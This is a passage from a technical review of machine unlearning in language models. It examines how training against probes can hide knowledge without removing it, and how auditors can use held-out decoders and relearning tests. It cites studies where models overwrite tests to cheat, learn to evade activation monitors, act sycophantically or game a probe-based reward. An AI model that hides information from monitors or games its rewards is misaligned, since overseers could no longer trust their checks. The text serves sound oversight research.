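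Reisizadeh and colleagues describe much larger effects in the text of the paper than in its tables. They write that PARS reduced verbatim recall after relearning by 61% and knowledge by 19% relative to SAM, but the figures in their table give reductions of 35% and 10%. They call the forgetting on TOFU "perfect", although the score of 13.0 is about half that of the original model. They also report an 82.7% reduction in leakage over 64 attempts, but the table shows a fall from 84.3 to 73.7, or 13%. The tables are the better guide because they show the value for each method. They don't show the spread across training runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

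### Which tests were independent

Reisizadeh and colleagues illustrate PARS's success with the question about the year of a party, mentioned at the start. A decoder at layer 28 recovered 2005 from the models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM, but produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" from the PARS model. Reisizadeh and colleagues fitted this decoder anew, on questions instead of articles, so its failure is stronger evidence than the failure of a frozen probe would be. But it has the same form as the decoders in the PARS objective, and layer 28 is one of the four layers that PARS trained against. The paper also plots readings at other layers, using the same kind of decoder.

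Relearning, repeated sampling and prompt attacks are outside that family. *Leak@k* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, explains why sampling matters. Most tests check only the model's most likely answer. But if the model samples the first token of the forgotten answer, the remaining tokens can become much more likely. The paper's measure therefore uses the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers.

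With 64 attempts, PARS still scored 73.7 on TOFU and 80.6 on MUSE. Each was the lowest score in its comparison, but only slightly below 75.9 for NPO on TOFU and 83.3 for SAM on MUSE. A retrained reference would also get some answers right in 64 attempts, so the scores don't measure how much knowledge remains. The measure may have other problems, since the RMU model scored 96.7 on TOFU, higher than the model with no unlearning.

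The prompt attack searches for a string of tokens that makes the model reveal forgotten answers, then adds it to new questions. On TOFU, the overlap between the model's responses and the correct answers was 0.198 for PARS and 0.219 for NPO. On MUSE, it was 0.093 for PARS and 0.096 for SAM. Together with the relearning tests, these results suggest that PARS made articles harder to recover, but give little sign that it removed facts more thoroughly.

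On one more test, a membership score, PARS gets by far the lowest result, which Reisizadeh and colleagues treat as better but which is probably a bad sign. The score measures how surprising the forget-set text is to the model. It takes each token's log-probability, subtracts the average expected under the model's predictions, divides by the standard deviation, and then averages the lowest 40% of these values. The original model scored -1.8, the other unlearned models between -3.1 and -6.3, and PARS -104.6.

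Suppose that a model considers only two tokens possible and gives the true one a probability $q$. If the average weights each token by its probability, the score for the true token is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

The score is $-2$ if the true token has a probability of 20%, and about $-100$ if the probability is 0.01%. With more tokens, a score of $-100$ still requires a probability no higher than about 0.01%. A model that was never trained on text about the authors would often spread its probability over many possible next words, but there is no reason it would repeatedly give the true word a probability near zero.

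The paper gives no score for a retrained reference, so it doesn't establish the right value, but that value is very unlikely to be near $-104.6$. Someone who wanted to know which texts PARS had unlearned could look for those with unusually low scores, much as an auditor can reverse the predictions of a probe that is nearly always wrong.

### Defences against one internal readout

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, had already tested whether protection against one decoder carries over to others. They deleted single facts by editing the parameters of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then tried to recover each fact. An attack succeeded if the correct answer was among 20 candidates.

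Two of their attacks used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers. The top-token attack collected the tokens with the highest probabilities at five layers. The rising-token attack collected those whose probability rose most from one layer to the next. A third attack sampled the model's answers to reworded questions and did not use the hidden states.

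They also designed two defences against the top-token attack. One edits the model to keep the answer out of the most likely tokens at each chosen layer. The other, maximum entropy, spreads the probabilities at those layers as evenly as possible. The table shows the success rate of each attack on 587 facts. For comparison, it includes a simpler edit that only lowers the answer's probability in the output.

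| Edit | Top-token attack | Rising-token attack | Rewording attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Answer kept out of top tokens | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

Keeping the answer out of the top tokens worked well against the attack it was designed for, but the rising-token attack still succeeded a fifth of the time. Both attacks used the same output matrix, and the defence covered nearly all the layers that the rising-token attack read. The attacks differed only in how they ranked tokens. An answer can stay just below the top tokens and still rise sharply between layers. The maximum entropy defence stopped both attacks, probably because it leaves no token that stands out.

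How well the defences worked depended on the model. On GPT2-XL, the top-token attack succeeded 6.3% of the time against either defence, and the rising-token attack 41.4%. On Llama-2-7B, neither attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. The rewording attack worked at least as well against the defended GPT-J models as against the one with the simpler edit. Training on reworded questions helped only when the attack used exactly the same rewordings.

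Patil and colleagues conclude that no single defence worked against every attack. None of their attacks fitted a new decoder to the edited model, so even the low success rates of the logit-lens attacks against the maximum-entropy defence don't show that the hidden states no longer contained the answer.

### Reducing dependence without a decoder

Shkabrii and colleagues try to avoid the choice of decoder. Their method, PINT, minimises the HSIC between the hidden states at the final layer and the tokens that follow in the forget set, while keeping retain-set states close to their original values. Like Obliviator, which minimises the same measure, PINT also targets nonlinear dependence. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that

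$$EM-EM_\perp\ \le\ C_\theta\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}.$$

Here $EM$ is the share of forget-set tokens that the model predicts correctly, and $EM_\perp$ is the share it would get right if the true tokens were drawn at random from the forget set. The factor $C_\theta$ is large if the model's predictions change sharply between nearby hidden states. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, the bound fell as memorisation fell.

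The bound concerns the model's own predictions. A new decoder could distinguish nearby states much more sharply and so recover more than the model does. PINT also acts only on the final layer, whereas Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered much of their text from earlier layers.

In one test further from the training objective, Shkabrii and colleagues used models trained on examples with added random noise, and checked whether the models' gradients still correlated with that noise after unlearning. A model that never saw the noise should show no correlation, so the clean level is known in advance. Of the methods they compared, only PINT removed the detectable trace while keeping the model nearly as capable as before.

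## When a probe stays useful after training against it

Training against a probe doesn't always ruin it. Outside unlearning, researchers have used probes to change a model's behavior and found that probes could still detect that behavior afterwards, as in Wehner and Fritz's October 2025 toxicity study.

### Making a small model less toxic

They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not been through the usual training to be polite. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier judged the responses. Before the experiment's training began, about 22% of the responses were toxic.

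Their first method was supervised fine-tuning. The model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments, as it might if a developer wanted the information in an unfiltered dataset but not its tone. The loss was

$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\,p(\bar h),$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the prediction error and $p(\bar h)$ is the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe gives to the average hidden state $\bar h$. They set $\lambda$ to 1.

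The second method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of responses. The original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and Wehner and Fritz used the probe to pick the least and the most toxic. Training then raised the probability of the less toxic response relative to the more toxic one. For comparison, they also used the text classifier to pick the pairs.

They ran both methods with one probe and with ten. They trained each of the ten on a different set of 500 responses, and the probes' weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. They used the ten probes in turn during fine-tuning and averaged the probes' scores for DPO.

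The table gives the AUC of three kinds of probe on the trained models. The held-out probes were not used in training, but they had the same form as the probes that were and were also fitted on the original model, so they are not a held-out family. The retrained probes are new ones fitted on the trained model.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
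| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

With fine-tuning, the penalty lowered the AUC of the probe it used from 0.974 to 0.942. A retrained probe reached 0.973, so toxicity was as easy to detect as before. Training against ten probes worked no better than training against one. Elazar and Goldberg similarly got only small and uneven gains from ensembles of adversaries.

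The DPO results are more surprising because probes worked worst on the model trained without any probe. Ten probes also did better than one with DPO, but Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if a developer can retrain the probe.

These results come from one training run per setting. The toxicity rates come from 100 test prompts, so the gap between 35% and 38% is three responses. If the AUCs come from the same 100 responses, the 0.770 is based on only 11 toxic ones and has a standard error of about 0.09. The gap between 0.770 and 0.926 would then be less than two standard errors.

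### Why a retrained probe was nearly enough

Wehner and Fritz believe that fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores for all responses but left their order much the same. AUC depends only on the order. If toxic responses score 2 and 3 and harmless ones 0 and 1, subtracting 5 from every score leaves the AUC at 1, but a monitor with its threshold at 1.5 would miss every toxic response until the threshold was lowered.

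Their penalty makes this outcome likely. It takes one average over all $N$ tokens in a training batch, so the gradient is the same for every token's hidden state $h_i$:

$$\nabla_{h_i}\,p(\bar h)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,w.$$

The penalty therefore cannot single out the toxic states. It pushes all the states in a batch in the same direction by the same amount, which is the constant shift described earlier.

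The pressure was also weak. The penalty cannot exceed 1, while the prediction error was about 3.5 per token. In a side experiment, Wehner and Fritz raised $\lambda$ as high as 1,000, and the toxicity rate still stayed between 32% and 42%. They report no AUCs for those runs, so the study doesn't show whether probes stay useful under heavier pressure.

A third reason is that a toxicity probe, like the virology probe described earlier, can rely on the words in the text. A competent model has to keep track of those words to continue the text, so a new probe will almost always find some trace of toxicity.

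A retrained probe with an AUC of 0.973 is useful for monitoring toxicity, but the same score on forgotten answers would mean that the unlearning had failed. *An Illusion of Unlearning* (2026) shows such a failure in an image classifier trained to forget airplanes. The classifier's output accuracy on airplanes fell to nearly zero within a few steps, while the accuracy of linear probes fitted to its hidden states hardly changed throughout the run.

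Whether a probe's accuracy is too high depends on its accuracy on the retrained reference. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, two unlearned classifiers never predicted the forgotten class, yet refitted linear probes identified it with 74.7% and 70.2% accuracy, compared with 45.1% for the retrained reference. With a third unlearning method, SCRUB, the accuracy was 46.0%, so refitted probes don't always detect a leftover signal.

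Refitting can also fail. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes an objective that made hidden states more similar to a reconstruction of them, which removed whatever the reconstruction left out. Freshly retrained probes also lost accuracy. The paper concludes that the information was gone, but the results support this only for the kinds of probe it tested. It also found that a frozen probe's accuracy can fall to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and that an affine map between the old and new states restored accuracy in all nine cases tested. So a frozen probe's failure is weak evidence that a model has hidden anything.

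A probe refitted only on the original wording can also miss knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found a similar problem in tests of model outputs. Models that matched a retrained reference on the phrasings used in training still showed knowledge of the forgotten facts when tested on new paraphrases.

### Probes in the reward and probes in the loss

A developer can use a probe's score as a reward or put it in the loss and differentiate through it. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the text $y$, and $r_\theta(y)$ a reward that a probe computes from the model's hidden states for that text. The gradient of the average reward has two parts:

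$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb E\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first part makes well-scored texts more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only this part, because it treats the reward as a plain number. The second part changes the hidden states for a given text without changing the text. A probe loss on a fixed set of texts uses only this second part.

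Suppose a model is equally likely to write a rude reply, which the probe scores 0.9 for toxicity, and a polite one, which it scores 0.1. Training on the reward makes the polite reply more common. Training on the loss for the rude reply changes the hidden state until the probe scores that reply lower, but the model may keep writing it just as often.

Wehner and Fritz's two methods differ in this way. Their fine-tuning differentiates through the probe, whereas their DPO uses the probe only to choose the pairs. They suggest that DPO preserved detectability because the model had to keep the features that distinguish the two responses in a pair. But the DPO loss contains no probe score, and the model received only texts, whether the probe or the classifier chose them, so any incentive to keep those features would have to come from the choice of texts.

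*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an early use of a probe in a reward. Papadatos and Freedman used a probe to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and lowered the reward when the probe detected them. Language models trained on this reward became less sycophantic.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a model for correcting or retracting its own false claims. The probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text, so the second part of the gradient is zero by design. The trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations when probes flagged doubtful claims as it wrote, and 10% fewer without them. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's hidden states as on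 the frozen copy's, though this comparison used a single training run.

*Features as Rewards*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the work, concludes that changing behavior was far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't really test this. The reward was computed from the frozen copy, so changes to the trained model's hidden states could not have raised it, and training did not favor such changes. Prasad and colleagues are more careful and allow that further optimization might defeat the safeguard.

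A probe-based reward can also work when the probe reads the model being trained. In *Steering RL Training*, a model solving programming problems could cheat by overwriting the tests. A penalty from a probe, used only in the reward, prevented this in all three runs, although the probe was right only about 80% of the time. However, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models have learned to evade activation monitors even when the monitors affected training only through the reward.

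A probe used in the reward can also fail more simply, by rewarding the wrong texts. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, fitted a probe that distinguished right from wrong answers to arithmetic puzzles with an AUC of 0.98. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers raised a small model's accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When they used the same probe as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, because the model learned a style that the probe scored as correct. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer prevented the collapse.

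Most unlearning methods that use probes, including PRISM and PARS, differentiate through them. Switching to a reward would remove the direct pressure to rearrange hidden states, but a reward would only train the model to avoid certain texts, and it can avoid writing an answer that it still knows.

### The argument over training on interpretability tools

Probes are tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers on the forum LessWrong disagree about whether to use such tools in training. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two opponents. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. He wants developers to train only on a model's final output, because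 they need the tools to detect misbehavior.

The best argument for this position is that if training on a model's hidden states goes wrong, a developer has nothing further back to check. When training on outputs goes wrong, the developer can still check the model's written reasoning or hidden states. A commenter made this argument in reply to Nanda (2026), *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda answered that hidden states can support many different tools, so nonlinear probes might still work when linear ones fail, and a probe for one concept might still work after training against a probe for another. He added that this might be wrong and that researchers should find out by experiment.

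The opposing view is that the harm depends on how well the probe captures the structure that the model relies on. If the model needs the information in the form that the probe reads, hiding it would hurt the model's performance, and changing the behavior will be easier. Nanda argues that the probe only has to be harder to evade than the desired behavior is to learn.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about using a probe in the reward. Suppose a model cheats in 16 of 32 attempts and the probe is wrong 5% of the time. About 16 attempts will pass, and on average fewer than one of those will be a cheat the probe missed, so training mostly reinforces honest attempts. If the probe is in the loss instead, then according to the post, training will probably make a small change to the hidden states, because that is much easier than changing a complicated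 behavior.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the probe has captured the right structure, which is a problem for this view. Before using their probe as a reward, Yeung and Ramaswamy moved the model's hidden states along the direction that the probe used. This affected the model's accuracy no more than moving them in a random direction did, so the probe could predict correct answers very well from a direction that apparently did little to produce them. Byrnes accepts that a tool might one day be good enough that no unwanted thought could escape detection, but he considers this unlikely. For current language models, he agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz.

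Nanda is more worried about probes that a developer keeps refitting during training. He reasons that a frozen probe can probably be replaced afterwards, whereas repeated refitting may produce a model that no probe can read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, however, found that training against continuously updated probes, both linear and nonlinear, made models less harmful and less dishonest, and that probes fitted from scratch could still detect both properties.

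In unlearning, though, a model that no probe can read satisfies the training objective. Training also has no easy alternative. Gemma already gave harmless responses more than three quarters of the time, so DPO only had to make them more common. A model that knows a fact has no similar tendency to act as if it didn't, and shifting a few hidden states may be much easier than removing the fact from its parameters.

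## Held-out probe families and nonlinear decoders as safeguards

A model may learn to pass one family of probes, so an obvious safeguard is to keep another family for the final check. A held-out probe family is one that the developer used neither in the unlearning objective nor to choose among unlearned models. It helps only if it can detect information that the training probes could not.

### What to hold out

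A probe's reading depends on six choices, and a model can hide knowledge from a probe through any of them.

| Choice | In training | Held out | What the change could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the decoder | Logistic regression | A small neural network | An answer in the product of two coordinates |
| Layer | Layer 28 | Layers 10 and 31 | An answer the model retrieves later |
| Token position | Average over all tokens | Last token of the question | Signals that cancel in the average |
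| Label | Forget-set or harmless text | The answer to a question | Differences between facts on one topic |
| Prompts | Original wording | Paraphrases, indirect questions | Hiding that depends on the wording |
| Kind of output | One of four options | An answer written in full | Knowledge that the ranking of options misses |

A new random seed changes none of these. It doesn't even change a logistic regression probe trained with a penalty on large weights, because the loss has a single minimum. Refitting a probe changes only its weights, so the refitted probe still misses any information its family cannot decode.

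The held-out family also shouldn't be a weaker version of the training family. After training against a neural network, for example, logistic regression on the same hidden states is useful only for detecting incomplete training, as in the study of mouse age by Paul and colleagues.

The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of decoder. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods with indirect questions about forgotten facts. If the fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, one question asks which continent his country of citizenship is in. Other questions use modus tollens, which means rejecting a premise because its consequence is false. On the model Qwen3-14B, a method called PALU cut accuracy on direct questions by 80.4%, but accuracy on the modus tollens questions rose by 0.9%.

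No single type of question was always the hardest to suppress. RMU on a Llama model cut accuracy by only 22% on direct questions but by 88% on questions that combine several conditions. Some indirect questions are also easier to guess, since a model that doesn't know the country may still get the continent right. These tests measured outputs, but a probe fitted and tested on one type of question could also miss knowledge that other types would reveal.

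### What each kind of decoder can catch

**Multilayer probes** are small neural networks that can compute products and thresholds, so they can read the two-coordinate secret that defeats logistic regression. They are also harder to fit than linear probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared the two kinds on small models trained on artificial sequence tasks. The multilayer probe scored 0.969 to the linear probe's 0.961 in one comparison, but 0.525 to 0.560 in another. Because a multilayer probe can imitate a linear one, its lower score must come from the fitting. An auditor should therefore run both. These models weren't trained to hide anything from a linear probe, so the results don't show that nonlinear probes are unnecessary after unlearning.

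Kernel probes compare each new hidden state with all the examples used to fit them. A quadratic kernel covers every product of two coordinates, but a state with 4,000 coordinates has about 8 million such products. If only one of them matters, a few hundred examples may not be enough to find it. An RBF kernel can represent almost any smooth boundary, but it needs examples near every part of that boundary.

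**Nearest-neighbour probes** give each new state the label of the most similar states in the fitting data. They can recover an answer from scattered clusters with no overall pattern, as long as similar states share the same answer. Irrelevant variation can easily cause errors. Suppose one coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the answer, and 4,000 others are independent noise with variance 1. A different answer adds 4 to the squared distance between two states, but the noise adds about 8,000, with a standard deviation of about 180. The nearest neighbour is then almost as likely to have the wrong answer as the right one, although a linear probe with enough examples would find the coordinate. The variation in real hidden states is less evenly spread, so the problem is usually milder.

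**Decision trees** split the data on one coordinate at a time. A tree can detect whether a coordinate lies between 1 and 2, which a single linear boundary cannot do. The two-coordinate secret is harder for it. Neither coordinate helps by itself, so a tree that picks the most useful split at each step has no basis for starting with either one. Rotating the hidden states also changes what a tree can find, while a linear probe can compensate by rotating its weights.

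**Generative decoders** can recover answers that are not on any list of options, as in the tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues. They are also the most likely of the five to add knowledge of their own, especially if the decoder is a pretrained language model.

In practice, none of these families includes all the others, even when one could represent the same function in theory. An auditor with time for only a few should vary the layer, prompts and label as well as the decoder, because decoders trained on the same averaged vector will all miss an answer that the averaging removed.

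### How strong a decoder should be

A weak decoder can miss knowledge in the model, while a strong one can learn the facts from its own training examples and only appear to find them there. Researchers disagreed about this trade-off years before anyone applied probes to unlearning.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, favour probes that cannot easily memorise. They fitted probes to hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. In a control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy.

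| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained almost nothing on the real task but was far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer helped, but dropout, a popular way to limit overfitting, did not reliably help.

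Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the opposite view and recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. If a probe predicts the label $Y$ from the hidden state $X$ with distribution $q$, and the true distribution is $p$, then

$$H(Y)-H_q(Y\mid X)=I(X;Y)-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X))\big].$$

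Here $H_q$ is the probe's cross-entropy loss, and KL measures how far its predictions are from the true distribution. KL is never negative, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. On this view, finding the structure in the hidden states is the same as learning the task.

Pimentel and colleagues replace random labels with a different control, a simplified version of the hidden state, such as one that keeps only the word's identity. For parts of speech, BERT's hidden states gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as the control is random.

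The inequality is correct, but mutual information is the wrong target for factual knowledge because a strong enough decoder can succeed even on the retrained reference by memorising the answers. Hewitt and Liang's worry is therefore serious in unlearning. But a weaker probe is a poor remedy, because the model may have been trained to evade exactly that kind of probe.

Random labels are also an imperfect guide to a probe's strength. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reads a language model through a prompt. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper had suggested that it was relatively weak. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020)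 offers a compromise by counting the probe's size as part of the description length of the labels. A strong probe is then acceptable, but anything it has to memorise worsens its score.

An auditor of unlearning can use strong decoders and control for memorisation in two other ways. One is to test the decoder on facts that were not used to fit it. All questions about a fact, including paraphrases, must go on the same side of the split, and on TOFU so must all questions about an author. An ordinary classifier cannot predict an answer that was absent from its training data, so the auditor may need a label that applies across facts. For example, the auditor can train a probe to distinguish true from false statements about some authors and then test it on statements about others.

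The other control is to fit the same decoder, with the same data and effort, on the retrained reference. Suppose that its accuracy on unseen facts is 70% for the original model, 40% for the unlearned one and 38% for the reference. The share of the original advantage that remains is

$$\frac{0.40-0.38}{0.70-0.38}=0.06.$$

If the decoder brings in outside knowledge or guesses well, it should do so on all three models, so most of that effect cancels.

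An auditor who cannot build the reference can still use shuffled labels, but the shuffling has to preserve the shortcuts a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state would lead a model to the right answer. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main results still beat their controls, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. In unlearning, the auditor could shuffle years only among questions that ask for a year, so that a probe cannot beat its control just by recognising the type of question.

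### Using up a held-out family

Once a developer uses a held-out family's readings to make decisions, it stops being held out. Suppose a developer trains 20 unlearned models, and the held-out probe's true accuracy on each is 0.60. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, about what 270 test questions would give. The lowest of 20 independent errors averages 1.87 standard deviations below zero. If the developer picks the model with the lowest reading, that reading will average about 0.544, which is 0.056 below the true accuracy and makes the unlearning look better than it is. The expected error is 0.035 for the best of five models and 0.075 for the best of 100. It is smaller if every model is tested on the same questions, because the models then share some of the error.

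A new set of questions removes most of this bias, but the runs will usually differ in their true readings as well. If the true readings have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the error has one of 0.03, the observed readings have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the best of 20 runs looks about 0.093 better than the average. Luck accounts for about 0.034 of this. The other 0.060 is a real reduction in what this probe family can read, but the developer may have picked the run that hid the knowledge best. Repeating this selection over many rounds of redesign slowly trains against the held-out family.

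The final reading should therefore come from a probe family whose results the developer has not seen, and the developer should report how many runs and settings preceded that reading. An outside auditor can keep the details of the family secret until the model is final. Once those details are published, other developers can train against the same family, so it no longer works as a held-out test for future models.

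If an auditor tries many probes and reports the highest score, a clean model may look as if it still has the knowledge. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the probe on one half of the test questions and reporting its score on the other half.

### Relearning tests

A relearning test fine-tunes the model's parameters and does not require a decoder, so it can detect knowledge that never reaches the hidden states, as may happen with RMU.

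The choice of fine-tuning data largely determines what the test shows. If the data contain the forgotten facts, the model may relearn them. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method of the same name, fine-tuned models for one pass through TOFU's forget set. The BLADE method had scored 0.010 for leakage in a comparison on the smallest forget set, against 0.615 to 1.825 for seven other methods, but both it and the runner-up, PDU, deteriorated after this fine-tuning. The retrained reference would also learn something from the same data, so the deterioration alone doesn't show how much knowledge had remained.

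Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. The result held for every method they tested, including gradient ascent and RMU, as long as the unlearning had preserved performance on other tasks. Since the fine-tuning data did not contain the tested answers, most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

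Fine-tuning on the retain set is an even cleaner test, because the retain set contains none of the knowledge that should be gone. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) cites recent work in which this alone restored knowledge, and another study in which a single fine-tuning step was enough.

Comparing unlearning methods by how much accuracy models regain can be misleading. If one model goes from 25% to 50% and another from 40% to 52%, the second regains less but ends with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by saving models throughout unlearning and comparing those with nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten questions and similar damage to general language ability. It then fine-tunes each model and scores it on held-out questions. Adding the paper's method, MCU, which targets the minor components of hidden states (the directions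 in which they vary least), lowered accuracy after relearning on both datasets. Stronger initial suppression therefore does not fully explain the improvement.

As with probes, a failed relearning attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. Another learning rate, more steps or different examples might succeed, and a developer can train a model to resist a particular relearning procedure. The retrained reference is again the right control. If it needs 500 steps to learn the facts and the unlearned model needs 20, the unlearned model retained something that made them easier to learn.

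Rounding the parameters to fewer digits is another test that uses no probe and no new data. Qian and colleagues include it because unlearning often changes parameters very little. A parameter that moved from 0.50 to 0.52 returns to 0.5 when rounded to one decimal place.

### The information-decomposition audit

An audit published in January 2026 might seem to avoid the choice of probe by measuring information directly. Goel and colleagues compare the hidden states of the original model, $B$, with those of the unlearned model, $U$. The label $Y$ is whether a text belongs to the forget set. They split the information that the original model holds about this label into two parts:

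$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{unlearned}}+I_{\text{residual}}.$$

Residual knowledge is information that the original and unlearned models share, and unlearned knowledge is information that only the original model has. The full decomposition also includes information that only the unlearned model has and information that requires both models together.

The audit estimates the residual part by fitting one logistic regression to each model's last layer, with a penalty when the two probes disagree. The estimate is the entropy of the label minus the probes' average loss, so it depends on the decoder family just as an ordinary probe does. If unlearning recodes the label as the product of two coordinates, the best logistic regression on the unlearned model always outputs 0.5. The other probe has to match it, so the estimated residual is zero bits even though the unlearned model still contains the full bit.

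This also affects the other half of the decomposition, the estimate of unlearned knowledge. If the original model's total is accurate, any residual knowledge that the probes miss counts as unlearned, so the estimate overstates how much the method removed. Goel and colleagues nevertheless describe the unlearned part as verifiably erased, which the estimate cannot establish.

The published figures don't fit the equation either. The two parts should add up to the same total for every unlearning method, because the total depends only on the original model. For the Llama model on TOFU, the totals are 0.63 bits for gradient ascent, 0.74 for NPO and 0.89 for RMU. The other two models show the same pattern. The estimates are therefore too inconsistent to read as exact amounts of information.

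The audit is still useful for finding failures. Across three model families, residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership score.

Goel and colleagues also use the two probes at run time to decide when the model should refuse to answer. The model refuses if both probes confidently assign a question to the forget set. In one example, the original model's probe gives a 0.95 probability that the question belongs to the forget set, and the unlearned model's probe gives 0.17. They count this as successful unlearning, so the model answers, but the figures would be the same if the knowledge were still present and only hidden from the second probe.

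They suggest that future methods could minimise residual knowledge during training. That would turn the audit into another training target, so an auditor would need a different probe family to check the result. They also mention HSIC as an alternative estimator, which needs no fitted decoder but still requires choosing a kernel.

### ERUF and DareU

Two methods from 2026 show how much the independence of the checks can vary. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) describes ERUF, which tries to make a model forget a particular person. ERUF records the model's internal activations on prompts about the person and on other prompts, then takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. A temporary module shrinks the hidden state along this direction when the signal is strong. Training then teaches the model to prefer the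 answers it gives with the module in place. Further penalties lower the probability of the original facts and of the person's name.

Two of their main measures are close to these targets. The first is how often the model mentions the person's name. The second, EL10, is the probability of up to ten words associated with the person during the first ten tokens of an answer, relative to the original model. If there are too few such words, pieces of the name fill the list. Removing the name penalty from training raised EL10 from 0.066 to 1.275. This is consistent with the penalty's aim, but it makes EL10 a poor independent check.

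Mahmood and colleagues also found that hidden states moved 5.9 times as far on prompts about the person as on harmless ones. This shows that the change was selective, but a constant shift could produce the same ratio without removing any facts.

Questions that avoid the name are a better test. On Llama-3.1-8B, the indirect and adversarial questions together recovered information about the person 63.9% of the time before unlearning and 20.2% afterwards. With questions in other languages, the rate fell from 84.5% to 32.8%. On a separate benchmark covering four pop stars, the overlap with correct answers fell from 0.742 to 0.362 for questions, but only from 0.788 to 0.601 for fill-in-the-blank prompts. The main results don't include a refitted probe or a relearning test. Mahmood and colleagues describe the effect as attenuation and accept that fine-tuning might recover more information.

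DareU, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), trains a small language model to read an answer and predict which data owner's texts influenced it. It then freezes this classifier and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that the classifier does not attribute to the owner who wants to be forgotten. The reward does not depend on the hidden states of the model being trained, so it puts no direct pressure on that model to rearrange them.

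Their check used two other text attribution methods, a classifier built on a different language model and a search for watermarks they had placed in the training texts. The table shows how strongly each method attributed answers to the forgotten owner.

| Model | Training classifier | Second classifier | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
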